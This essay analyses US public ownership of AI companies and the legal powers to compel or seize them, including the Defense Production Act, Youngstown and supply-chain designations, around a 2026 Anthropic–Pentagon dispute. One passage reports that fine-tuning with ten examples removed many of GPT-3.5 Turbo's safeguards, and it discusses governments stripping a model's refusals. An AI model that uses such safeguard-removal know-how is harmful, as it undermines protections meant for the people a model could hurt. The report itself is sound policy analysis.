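Even when a regulator can block a dangerous model, shareholders still take the profits and executives still choose what to build next. Some economists and writers on the left therefore want the state to own AI companies, wholly or in part. In June 2026 President Trump hinted that he favoured public stakes, while David Sacks, his former AI adviser, warned against nationalisation, as Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*.

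### What each form of ownership controls

Public ownership takes several forms, which give the government very different amounts of control.

| Form | What the government controls | Could it have dropped Anthropic's two restrictions in February 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Full nationalisation | Everything, including who runs the company and who may use its models | Yes, by order |
| Minority stake with votes | Its share of the votes | Only with other shareholders' support |
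| Non-voting shares held for citizens | Nothing, though citizens get money | No |
| Golden share | A veto over listed decisions | Only if the list covered contract terms |
| Public corporation | The board, through appointments | Yes, once the board agreed |
| State laboratory alongside private ones | Its own models | No, but the Pentagon would have had another supplier |

The Trump administration has taken stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The government announced a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, days after Trump called on Intel's chief executive to resign. A 10% shareholder can't normally dismiss anyone, so Trump's influence over Intel probably comes more from his office than from the shares.

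Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much larger public stake. His bill, described in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (Avi-Yonah, 2026), would make the largest AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund. Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. They would use the fund's shareholder votes "to block decisions that hurt the American people", according to a bill summary quoted by Newsday. With half the votes, the fund could block a proposal that needs a majority, but it would need other shareholders' support to pass one.

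The fund would also pay out 5% of its value each year. Avi-Yonah, who teaches law at the University of Michigan, points out that AI companies don't usually pay dividends, so the government would have to sell shares to raise the cash. If the fund sold 5% of its holding every year, its stake in each company, and the votes that come with it, would shrink from half to about 30% after ten years.

Non-voting shares avoid that problem because they carry no control to lose. Alaska already pays its residents roughly $1,000 to $3,000 a year from oil revenues, according to The American Prospect (2026). Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* reported that Sam Altman has discussed giving the government 5% of OpenAI and suggested that other leading companies contribute similar stakes to a public fund.

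A golden share can give more control than its size suggests. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, writes that the administration used its golden share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Vetoing the closure had the same effect as ordering the company to keep the plant running. If a golden share in an AI company let the government veto the ending of government contracts, the government could make the company keep supplying the army.

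The usual American model for a public corporation is the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned electricity company created in 1933. Kim recalls in *Why we need a TVA for AI* that Congress first rejected Henry Ford's offer to buy the government's factories on the Tennessee River and lease its dam. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) propose dividing each company in two, with a national laboratory developing the models and local or regional utilities running the data centres and charging regulated prices.

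A state laboratory could also work alongside private companies. Schneier and Sanders say Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories. *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, on Schneier on Security, argues that a public model could set a standard of price, quality and ethics for private companies to match.

### The case for taking the companies over

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues for public ownership mainly because he thinks AI is dangerous. He cites Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10%, and Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic because he thought it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Outsiders can't see inside the laboratories, so they can't tell whether the companies are building something that could cause extinction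 or are exaggerating to impress investors. Ackerman thinks neither possibility is a reason to leave the companies' leaders in charge.

When Ackerman republished the column as *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, he called this "a sovereignty question" and said the owners should get nothing. France paid heavily for the companies it nationalised in the 1980s. Ackerman would instead use the Defense Production Act to take the companies without compensation, though it is unclear whether the law permits this.

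He is unfair to Anthropic when he takes the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries in its leaked bill to mean that the company thinks a model should be permitted to harm up to 50 people. The threshold only determines when the government could keep a model off the market, and doesn't excuse a company whose model harms fewer people.

His main argument doesn't depend on this. If a company's own researchers think its product might kill everyone, it seems reckless to leave the decision to its shareholders. But Hubinger's estimate is at least as good a reason not to build the technology. Government ownership wouldn't make a model with a 10% chance of killing everyone any safer, unless the government was willing to stop development.

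In May 2026, Taimur Baig, chief economist of the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, made a more limited case for nationalising only parts of the industry. Khanna (2026) sets out their reasoning in *Who should own AI?* before disagreeing with it. They compare AI to nuclear technology, which states control because it can light a city or destroy one. Advanced AI could likewise help people do useful work, or help someone attack a power grid or design a lethal disease. They also worry that a few companies will supply systems that whole economies depend on, and that the owners will turn their wealth into political power. Finally, they argue that the public should receive some of the returns because it paid for much of the early research and produced the data that trained the models.

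In DBS's *Kopi Time E178*, a podcast about the article, Baig adds AI's strategic importance to the list. He and Annett also answer critics who say it is too late to nationalise AI companies or that doing so would harm innovation. They do this partly by pointing to strategic assets that were publicly owned in the 20th century.

The public's claim to a share of the returns is the easiest to meet, but it doesn't justify public control. A tax or non-voting shares could pay people for their data without giving officials a say in how a model behaves. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) rejects the claim to payment as well, because "influence does not create ownership". That is a fair objection to the idea that writing a book gives its author a share in every company that learns from it. It is a weaker objection to a higher tax on AI companies, because a legislature can tax any industry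 without claiming to own it.

The public would have a stronger claim to own AI companies if it had rescued them. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that if the AI bubble bursts and taxpayers pay for a bailout, they should become the owners. Schneier and Sanders would also wait until the companies had failed in the market. Investors who needed public money to survive would have little reason to object to giving the public shares in return. But in late 2026 investors still valued Anthropic at hundreds of billions of dollars, so a bailout remained hypothetical.

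### Aschenbrenner's forecast of a state project

In a widely read 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted that the US government would take charge of advanced AI even without pressure from socialists. He thought that by 2026 or 2027 officials would be asking whether they needed an AI version of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atom bombs. He expected the government to then bring the laboratories and the big cloud companies into a consortium. *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders*, published by Faster, Please!, describes this consortium as "government-orchestrated—but voluntary".

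He was roughly right about when officials would become interested. But by December 2026 the government hadn't merged the laboratories. It had excluded one of the best of them from defence work, temporarily held back models made by two, and bought shares mostly in companies that make chips or mine minerals. Altman said in March that it might be better if building artificial general intelligence were a government project, but that this didn't seem "super likely on the current trajectory", according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

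Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation has already begun, because it usually starts with equity stakes, procurement, export controls and national security vetoes. This uses the word too broadly, because the export controls that took Anthropic's models off the market in June didn't give the government the company's weights, staff or profits.

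### Competition, staff and the power of the state

Thierer argues that a government that owned AI companies would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support, so companies would compete for officials' favour instead of for customers. His example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American air fares and routes. Alfred Kahn, the economist President Carter put in charge of the board, concluded that the airlines had captured it so completely that the only remedy was to abolish it. The board regulated airlines but didn't own them, so the example counts against licensing too.

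Khanna objects that governments build cautiously, and that a nationalised laboratory would probably produce "slower and less capable AI". People who fear that AI is moving too fast see this as an advantage, but slower development, like a compulsory waiting period, could help Chinese developers catch up.

Khanna, much like Ben Thompson, also thinks the nuclear comparison fails because software is harder to control than uranium. He is right about models whose weights are public, but a company needs huge data centres to train the next frontier model, and a state can control access to those. Khanna more or less accepts this. He says the case for nationalisation is strongest for the few most capable models and very weak for the thousands of firms that build products on top of them.

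The state could seize weights and data centres, but it couldn't make researchers stay. Schneier and Sanders would put the staff on civil-service pay and let anyone dissatisfied leave. That may work if the market has collapsed and few companies can offer more. Ackerman would seize companies that are still thriving and pay their owners nothing, presumably including employees who own shares. Many of those employees could find better jobs elsewhere. Some might leave regardless of pay, like the Google DeepMind researchers who resigned over military contracts.

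Ownership would also give the government a reason to regulate AI companies leniently. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that the government would be like a referee with "a personal stake in the teams". Senator Sanders expects his fund to be worth $7 trillion, so its 5% annual payout would be $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each American. A regulator that blocked a profitable model would then reduce every voter's payment.

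The most serious objection is that nationalisation would give very capable models to governments, which, unlike companies, already have police, prisons and armies. Thierer quotes Greg Lukianoff, who runs the free-speech group FIRE, warning that a government monopoly on advanced AI could "dominate and distort the production of knowledge itself". Baig and Annett want public ownership to stop the owners of AI from gaining political power, but it would hand the technology to people who already have a lot of political power. Ackerman's position is particularly awkward because he objects to the AI industry embedding itself in what he calls the "Security State", yet his remedy would make the industry fully part of the state.

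Private ownership doesn't give complete protection either. Thierer complains that the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission threatened private broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. But a private broadcaster can sue the government, and so could Anthropic, while a company whose directors are appointed by the government realistically can't.

### What happened at the Tennessee Valley Authority

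*Vlade naj UI urejajo, ne pa si jo lastijo*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, warns against confusing government ownership with public ownership. Anyone can use a public park, while shares in a company give influence to whoever controls them. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is a good test of whether the difference matters, because the federal government has owned it for more than 90 years and, according to Grist's *The Nation’s Largest Public Utility Is Going Back to Coal*, it once prided itself on political independence.

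The TVA Act of 1933 protected the staff from politics better than it protected the board. It requires the company to hire and promote people on merit and forbids political tests. The president appoints the directors with the Senate's consent and must remove any director who breaks the merit rule. Congress may also remove a director by a resolution of both houses. The Act doesn't say that the president may dismiss directors only for misconduct. In 1938 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed the chairman, Arthur Morgan, for reasons other than breaking the merit rule. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal two years later, which left directors with little protection against dismissal by the president.

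The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reported that in August 2020 President Trump dismissed the TVA's chair over the agency's decision to outsource jobs overseas, and warned "any federally appointed board" that it could expect the same treatment if it betrayed American workers. The TVA then reversed the decision, according to WPLN News.

In 2025 Trump dismissed three Democratic directors of the TVA. A statement to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2025) complained that this upended the "convention" of a bipartisan board. Presidents can ignore such a convention. By early April the board had too few members to take formal decisions, according to WHQR's *TVA board lacks quorum after Trump fires 2 board members* (2025). It regained a quorum on 12 January 2026, when four Trump appointees were sworn in, according to Power 107's *TVA to keep two coal-fired power plants operating indefinitely*.

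A month later the new board voted unanimously to keep open two coal plants the TVA had planned to retire. It also moved to delete language about renewable energy and diversity, according to WUOT's *After Trump's shakeup, TVA board votes to keep coal burning* (2026). In March Trump instructed the board to cap every employee's total pay at $500,000 (White House, 2026). A similar cap at a nationalised AI company would probably drive out many of its best researchers.

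The coal decision might have been sensible anyway. Camacho (2026) reported in *TVA board reverses coal shutdowns* that the board cited growing demand for electricity as well as Trump's declaration of an energy emergency. The old board wasn't closely accountable to the public either. WPLN News observed that the old board had not challenged the TVA's major decisions in recent years and had repeatedly left decisions about new gas plants to the chief executive. The TVA's roughly ten million customers can't vote for its directors.

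A supporter of Hegseth's view of democracy could say that the TVA worked properly, because voters chose Trump and the company changed course. Letting election results change a company's course is a reasonable way to run power stations, but it's more dangerous when the company's product can be used to watch citizens or influence what they read.

If Anthropic had been a public corporation under the TVA's rules, Trump could have replaced its directors in February 2026 instead of waiting for Amodei to answer an ultimatum. The Senate would still have had to confirm their successors, which is a real but clumsy check. The TVA went about nine months without a quorum, and several new AI models can appear in that time.

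### Whether better rules could keep the president out

Senator Sanders's commission would have more protection from the president than the TVA's board, because Congress would supply the list of candidates and the commission would have to be bipartisan. But it could end up much like the TVA's board if the president could dismiss commissioners who voted against his wishes, so the rules on dismissal may matter more than those on appointment.

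According to a summary of his article, Kalash would protect a public stake by limiting its votes and keeping it in a separate fund, with barriers to stop politicians from influencing the models or the regulators. This would probably work financially. But restricting what officials can do with the shares also restricts what they can do about a dangerous model, so the fund would meet Baig and Annett's demand for returns but leave their fears about safety to a regulator.

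Baig and Annett also compare AI with central banking, where many countries combine public ownership with some independence from the government of the day. But a central bank has a fairly narrow job, and outsiders can check the inflation rate. The managers of a public AI company would have to decide what a model may say about politics, which weapons it may help design and whom it may help monitor. It's hard to write a mandate for all of that, and harder for voters to tell whether the managers have followed it.

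A state laboratory alongside private companies carries less risk. If a president filled it with loyalists, people could still use other models, and the private companies could still refuse government work and go to court. The Pentagon would also have a supplier that didn't impose its own red lines, so it would have less reason to threaten the others. But with that supplier available, a private company's refusal would do less to stop the government from using AI against its own citizens.

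## Whether a government can legally compel or seize an AI company

Congress could nationalise an AI company by passing a law and paying the owners. In February 2026 Hegseth proposed instead to use an existing law, the Defense Production Act (DPA), to make Anthropic supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms. Other laws let a president take over a plant or force an owner to sell property. Congress wrote most of these laws with factories and raw materials in mind, and no court has decided how they apply to an AI model.

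### Priority orders and allocation

Lately the Trump administration has used the DPA mostly to encourage companies rather than order them. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that in June 2026 it invoked the Act to let munitions makers reach voluntary agreements about supply problems. Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports that in October it invoked the Act again to offer money for oil production and refining. Hegseth, though, was probably threatening to use Title I, the part of the Act that lets the government compel companies.

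Title I contains two powers, both set out in the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*. One lets the president require a company to accept a defence contract and perform it before its other work. Officials rate these orders DO or DX. Under the procurement rules in *Priorities and Allocations*, DO orders go ahead of unrated ones, and DX orders go ahead of both DO and unrated orders. If a factory has promised its next thousand engines to a truck maker and the army places a rated order for them, the factory must supply the army before the truck maker.

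The other power, allocation, lets the president distribute "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks the national defence needs. During the Korean War, for example, the government rationed aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*). James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest appeals court, described the power's wording as the kind that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching", and found that the government has barely used allocation since then.

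According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president also can't use Title I without finding that a material is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that the military can't get enough of it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Scarcity would be hard to show for software, which a company can copy. But the statute requires these findings for controlling the general distribution of a material in the marketplace, and an order to supply one customer wouldn't obviously do that.

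### Three demands the Pentagon could make

Rozenshtein published his analysis two days before Hegseth's deadline. He argued that the legality of a DPA order would depend on what the government demanded, and that the government's legal case would weaken as it demanded more.

The government could use a priority order to be served first. If Anthropic were short of computing power, the order would put the Pentagon's requests ahead of other customers' requests for the same product. Rozenshtein considers this power well established, since agencies already use priority orders for software. It wouldn't have helped Hegseth, because he already had Claude and was objecting to the terms.

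Second, the government could demand the same model without the contractual restrictions, which is probably what Hegseth had in mind. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that officials threatened to use the software even if the company didn't agree. The government would argue that Claude is the same product whatever the contract permits, because the weights don't change. It could then rely on the allocation power, which lets the president set conditions. Anthropic would answer that its restrictions are part of what it sells, and that the government was demanding a product Anthropic doesn't offer to anyone.

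The distinction matters because it is unclear whether the DPA can make a company supply something it doesn't normally make. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have said it can. Baker thinks Congress would have had to grant that power clearly, and it didn't. The Commerce Department's regulations partly support Baker, because they let a company reject a rated order for an item it doesn't supply. They also let it reject an order from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. But both protections apply "unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise", in Rozenshtein's paraphrase, so the government could remove them.

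Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the DPA applies to AI, thought neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favoured the government. That seems right, and Anthropic's conduct slightly weakens its position. It had already given the Pentagon looser terms than it gave its commercial customers, which suggests that the terms can change while the product stays the same. Anthropic's best reply is that it had never sold Claude to anyone without the two disputed restrictions.

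The most far-reaching demand would be for Anthropic to retrain Claude to stop refusing. A retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could argue that the DPA covers retraining because it defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item, but Rozenshtein doubts that courts would agree. Under the major questions doctrine, judges are sceptical when the executive claims a vast power based on ambiguous wording. The Supreme Court had just used that doctrine against the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs.

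Rozenshtein's closest comparison is the FBI's dispute with Apple over locked iPhones. In one case, a magistrate judge in New York refused to order Apple to help because the government was asking for authority that Congress had chosen not to give it. The FBI was relying on the All Writs Act, an old law that only fills gaps in court procedure. The DPA explicitly lets the government compel companies, so the government would start from a better position against Anthropic. It might still lose if a judge thought Congress had meant only to let presidents reorder production and not to let them make companies redesign their products.

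Published disagreement with Rozenshtein is mostly about how to describe the threat. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), of the law firm Jones Walker, described it as an attempt to make a company redesign its product's "safety architecture", and called it probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history. That description fits an order to retrain much better than an order to drop two contract terms. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the threat's purpose, saying in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) that Congress had passed the DPA to mobilise industry, not to give officials "tools to extort American companies". The law professor Eugene Volokh reprinted much of Rozenshtein's analysis in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act* and asked readers to suggest credible contrary views, but offered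 none himself.

No judge had to choose between these readings. According to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat in favour of the supply-chain designation by 27 February. If the administration had issued a DPA order, Bullock expected Anthropic to comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order within days, because wilfully disobeying one is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. Anthropic could easily have paid the fine, but its executives would have had to take the risk of prison seriously. An uncertain power can therefore still be useful to a government. Baker observed that officials can sometimes get what they want in consultations because the law is in the background.

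### How long the DPA lasts

In early December 2026 the DPA was in force, but Title I was due to expire on 11 December. Congress has always given most of the Act an expiry date. In December 2025 it moved that date from 30 January to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap funding act then moved it to 11 December (Congressional Record, 2026). President Trump signed that act on 2 September, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

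Congress will probably extend the Defense Production Act (DPA) again. The Business Times' *Shutdown talks pick up as Democrats press to limit military action* reported that on 2 December negotiators were discussing another stopgap that would last until late March, but it didn't mention the DPA. The Act also lapsed for several weeks in October and November 2025. A lapse stops agencies from issuing new rated contracts but mostly doesn't affect existing ones, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*.

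A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the Act to September 2031 and limit the president's use of Title I's priority powers to declared national emergencies, declared natural disasters and public health emergencies. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but by mid-August the Senate had no matching bill. The president could still declare a national emergency on his own authority, so the limits would have stopped Hegseth from using Title I as an ordinary bargaining tool unless Trump was willing to call Anthropic's contract terms an emergency or rely on an emergency he had already declared.

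### Taking over a plant

Title II of the DPA included a power to requisition property. Congress let that title expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog group. An older and narrower law with no expiry date remains, 50 U.S.C. § 3816, from the Selective Service Act of 1948.

The president first decides that national security requires prompt delivery of "articles or materials" that Congress has authorised the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons programme. The government then orders them from a company that can produce them and tells the company that the order comes under this law. The company must put the order ahead of its other work and fill it on time. If it refuses or fails, the president may take immediate possession of its plant, mine or other facility and have a government agency run it. The government must pay fair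 compensation for the goods and rent for the plant. Anyone who wilfully refuses can go to prison for up to three years.

This law overlaps with the DPA. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, the Commerce Department's rulebook for rated orders, implements the priority powers of both laws. If the DPA lapsed, a president could still use the 1948 law to order shells or aircraft parts.

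It fits AI badly. Unlike the DPA, it doesn't mention services, and most customers use Claude as a service. A copy of the weights might count as an article, but Anthropic sells general-purpose models to banks and hospitals as well as armies, so it would be hard to argue that Congress had authorised their purchase exclusively for the armed forces. A version built only for the military would be more likely to qualify. The power to take possession would also be less useful than it was in 1948. Anthropic rents much of its computing power from Amazon and Google, so a government that seized the company's own premises would still have to reach the weights on someone else's machines.

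### Paying for the company

Eminent domain is the government's power to take private property for public use. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation, normally the market price. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property protected by the Fifth Amendment, and model weights are among the most valuable trade secrets.

But the president needs a law that authorises the taking. The general condemnation statutes apply to real estate, so they might cover a data centre but not a model. Another law lets the government use patented inventions and copyrighted works without permission and pay the owner later, but it doesn't cover trade secrets or require anyone to hand over a file.

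If Congress authorised the purchase of a whole AI company, the price would be very high. Anthropic is reportedly worth more than $900 billion, which is over 60% of the roughly $1.45 trillion that the administration requested for defence in 2027 (MeriTalk, *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*). The government could pay less by taking only a copy of the weights, since Anthropic would keep its own and carry on selling. The two sides would then argue over the copy's value. The Pentagon might point to the modest price in its 2025 agreement. Anthropic would say that this price was for restricted use, and that an extra copy in government hands increased the risk of theft.

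### Emergency powers

American law gives the president no general power to seize property in an emergency. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, declaring an emergency only activates powers that Congress has put in other statutes, and the president must specify which ones he is using. The best known of these statutes, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, lets him freeze or block dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. It lets him confiscate property only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreigners involved.

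Two wartime powers come closer to letting the government seize an AI company. When the country is at war or war is imminent, the president may take over a plant that can make arms or necessary supplies if its owner refuses a military order. Under the Communications Act of 1934, if he proclaims a state or threat of war, he may also have the government use or control facilities for "wire communication", with compensation to the owners. A lawyer could argue that a data centre is a plant, or that a chatbot answering questions over the internet is a communication facility. Congress wasn't thinking of either when it wrote these laws, so the major questions doctrine would be a problem here too.

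### The steel mills and Justice Jackson's three categories

A president might act without a statute. Harry Truman tried this in April 1952, during the Korean War, when steelworkers were about to strike. He ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to keep them running. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*.

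Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized this seizure. Two statutes permitted seizures at the time, the 1948 law and the DPA's Title II, but the government admitted that it hadn't met their conditions. Truman's power as commander-in-chief didn't allow him to take private property to keep factories running at home.

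Courts now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which sorts presidential actions into three categories:

- If Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president is in a "zone of twilight" where the outcome may depend on events.
- If the action conflicts with what Congress wants, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb", and he has only whatever the Constitution gives him alone.

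Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category, because Congress had provided other procedures and Truman had ignored them.

Suppose a president ordered the Pentagon to take the weights of Claude from Anthropic's servers and cited only his authority as commander-in-chief. His lawyers would argue that the case falls in the twilight zone because Congress has never considered model weights. But Congress let the general power to requisition property expire and kept a narrower one, in a 1948 law, that requires an order, a refusal and payment. A president who skipped those steps would be in much the same position as Truman. The lawyers could fairly reply that letting a power expire in 1953 isn't the same as forbidding it, but the 1948 law is still in force, so most judges would probably put the case in the third category.

 

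The order would be much safer legally if the government first placed a proper purchase order under the 1948 law and Anthropic refused it. The president could then claim to be acting in the first category, and the dispute would be over whether weights are "articles" and whether Congress had authorised their purchase exclusively for the armed forces.

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon might also have mattered. In 1941, as attorney general, Jackson had defended President Roosevelt's seizure of a strikebound North American Aviation plant. When the government cited this against him in 1952, Jackson answered that the aircraft company had binding contracts to supply the government and had all but consented to the seizure, while nobody claimed that the steel companies had such contracts. Anthropic did have an agreement in February 2026, but it included the restrictions.

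### Seizures that went ahead

President Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways in December 1917, when wartime traffic had jammed them. Congress had passed a law in 1916 that let the president take over transport systems in wartime. In March 1918 Congress guaranteed the owners payments based on their recent earnings, and they got the railways back in 1920. In Jackson's terms this was an easy case, because Congress had agreed to both the seizure and the payments.

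Montgomery Ward, a mail-order and department store company, was a harder case. It defied War Labor Board orders in a union dispute, and in April 1944 soldiers carried its chairman, Sewell Avery, out of his Chicago office. Roosevelt ordered a wider seizure that December, relying partly on a 1943 law covering plants, mines and facilities equipped to produce things useful to the war. A district judge held that a retailer wasn't producing anything. An appeals court disagreed by two votes to one, and the Supreme Court never settled the question because the army had returned the property before the case reached it.

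An AI company could face the same dispute over what counts as production. The appeals court's ruling suggests that judges may read such words broadly during a world war, but it came seven years before *Youngstown*.

The workers also supported the government, or at least didn't oppose it. Montgomery Ward's union wanted the company to obey the board, and the railway workers got a pay rise. If the government seized Anthropic to remove its restrictions, many of the employees the government needed would probably agree with the owners.

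### Whether forced retraining compels speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people express things they don't believe. Rozenshtein points out that if training a model involves editorial choices, an order to remove the model's refusals would make Anthropic express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court recognised that some choices about what a social media feed displays are protected expression. But several justices questioned how far this protection extends, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether it would still apply if a company left the choices to an AI.

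Anthropic could also cite *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Court held that Colorado couldn't make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. The government would prefer *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), which involved law schools that objected to the military's policy on gay service members. Their universities would lose federal money unless the schools gave military recruiters the same access as other employers. The Court held unanimously that this requirement regulated what the schools did, not what they said, and that Congress could have imposed it directly.

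Whether an order to retrain a model compels speech may depend on what the retrained model would do. An order to make Claude write propaganda looks like compelled speech. An order to make it steer a drone looks more like an order for a guidance system, particularly since Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons is mostly an engineering judgement. Surveillance falls in between, because a model that compiles a file on someone produces text, but nobody would take that text for Anthropic's opinion. The compelled-speech argument is much weaker against an order to hand over the existing model without contractual restrictions, since nobody at the company would have to write or train anything.

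### What the government would get

The steel mills Truman seized went back to their owners in working order after less than eight weeks. Model weights are different because the government could copy them long before a court ruled. A judge could order the government to delete its copies, but Anthropic would have trouble checking that none remained.

The Pentagon may not have needed to seize anything to keep using the version of Claude it had, since Anthropic couldn't shut it down. But the Pentagon lacked future versions, a model without trained refusals, and a legal right to ignore the restrictions.

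A government with full access to the weights could probably remove the model's refusals itself. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed many of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. Newer models may be more resistant, but a government could also spend far more. Doing the work itself would also avoid the compelled-speech problem, but it wouldn't address Amodei's point about reliability, because a model that no longer refuses to choose targets may still choose them badly.

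Running a seized model also takes computing power. MeriTalk reported that the administration requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure in its 2027 budget, but through a separate budget process that House appropriators called "risky and uncoordinated". Until the government has that infrastructure, it would need either the cooperation of cloud companies or another order to compel them.

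The biggest difficulty, as with nationalisation, is keeping the staff. The DPA's priority power excludes "contracts of employment", and the Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude, so an order to retrain Claude would bind Anthropic but not individual researchers. Much of a laboratory's knowledge about training is in its employees' heads and would leave with them.

A seized model would also become outdated quickly. At the pace of releases in 2026, a copy taken in February would probably be well behind the newest models by the end of the year. It could still sort intelligence reports, and a few months of use might be enough if the government needed an exceptional model to find flaws in its own networks during a cyberattack. But for long-term use, a willing supplier with a slightly worse model would usually be more valuable than a seized copy of the best one.

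Anthropic put its models on classified networks because it expected the government to keep to the contract. After a seizure, other cautious companies might refuse to install their weights on any machine the government controlled. The Pentagon would then depend more on suppliers' own servers, where a company can cut off access.

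## Whether a government may punish a company for refusing

A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else rather than seize anything. In her August ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free" to choose its AI vendor. The D.C. Circuit, which let the Pentagon go further than that, had no reason to disagree. *D.C. Circuit Review*, a column on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment, contrasted the Pentagon's actions with simply winding down the relationship.

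The two designations and the February orders also affected other agencies and contractors. Losing a contract puts a company back where it was before it had one, but these measures threatened Anthropic's business with customers who had never objected to its terms. Anthropic estimated that the measures together could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The lawsuits are about which of the measures are legal.

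### Two definitions of a supply-chain risk

Congress wrote the older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it feared that a global computer industry had left the Pentagon open to attack through its suppliers. In its 2012 instructions, the Pentagon described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The newer statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, dates from 2018 and is similar but worded more broadly.

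| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the Pentagon may do | Exclude the supplier from work on national security systems | Exclude the supplier's products from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon |
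| What the secretary must find | Exclusion is necessary, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Warning the company first | The statute doesn't require it | The statute requires it unless the matter is urgent |
| Result for Anthropic | Judge Lin struck down the designation | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation |

Judges had almost no precedent to guide them on either law. Just Security found no public record of the Pentagon designating any company under § 3252, although the department doesn't have to disclose such decisions. Lawfare identified one publicly reported use of these powers, against the software company Acronis AG in 2025, and no earlier case law.

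### Why Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic

Judge Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same even without the speech.

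The government argued that a contract negotiation isn't speech. Lin answered that Amodei had been arguing publicly about how far the government should use frontier AI, which is a matter of public concern even if a contract is also at stake. Her evidence of motive came largely from the officials' own words. In his announcement, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen.

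The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused privately. Lin didn't believe this, because the Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's restrictions for about two years and nobody there had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. She also stressed that the punishment came the day after Amodei's public refusal. That timing proves less than she suggests, because the punishment also fell on the day of Hegseth's deadline, and he had threatened the designation before Amodei's statement. The officials' written complaints about publicity are better evidence that Anthropic was punished for speaking publicly.

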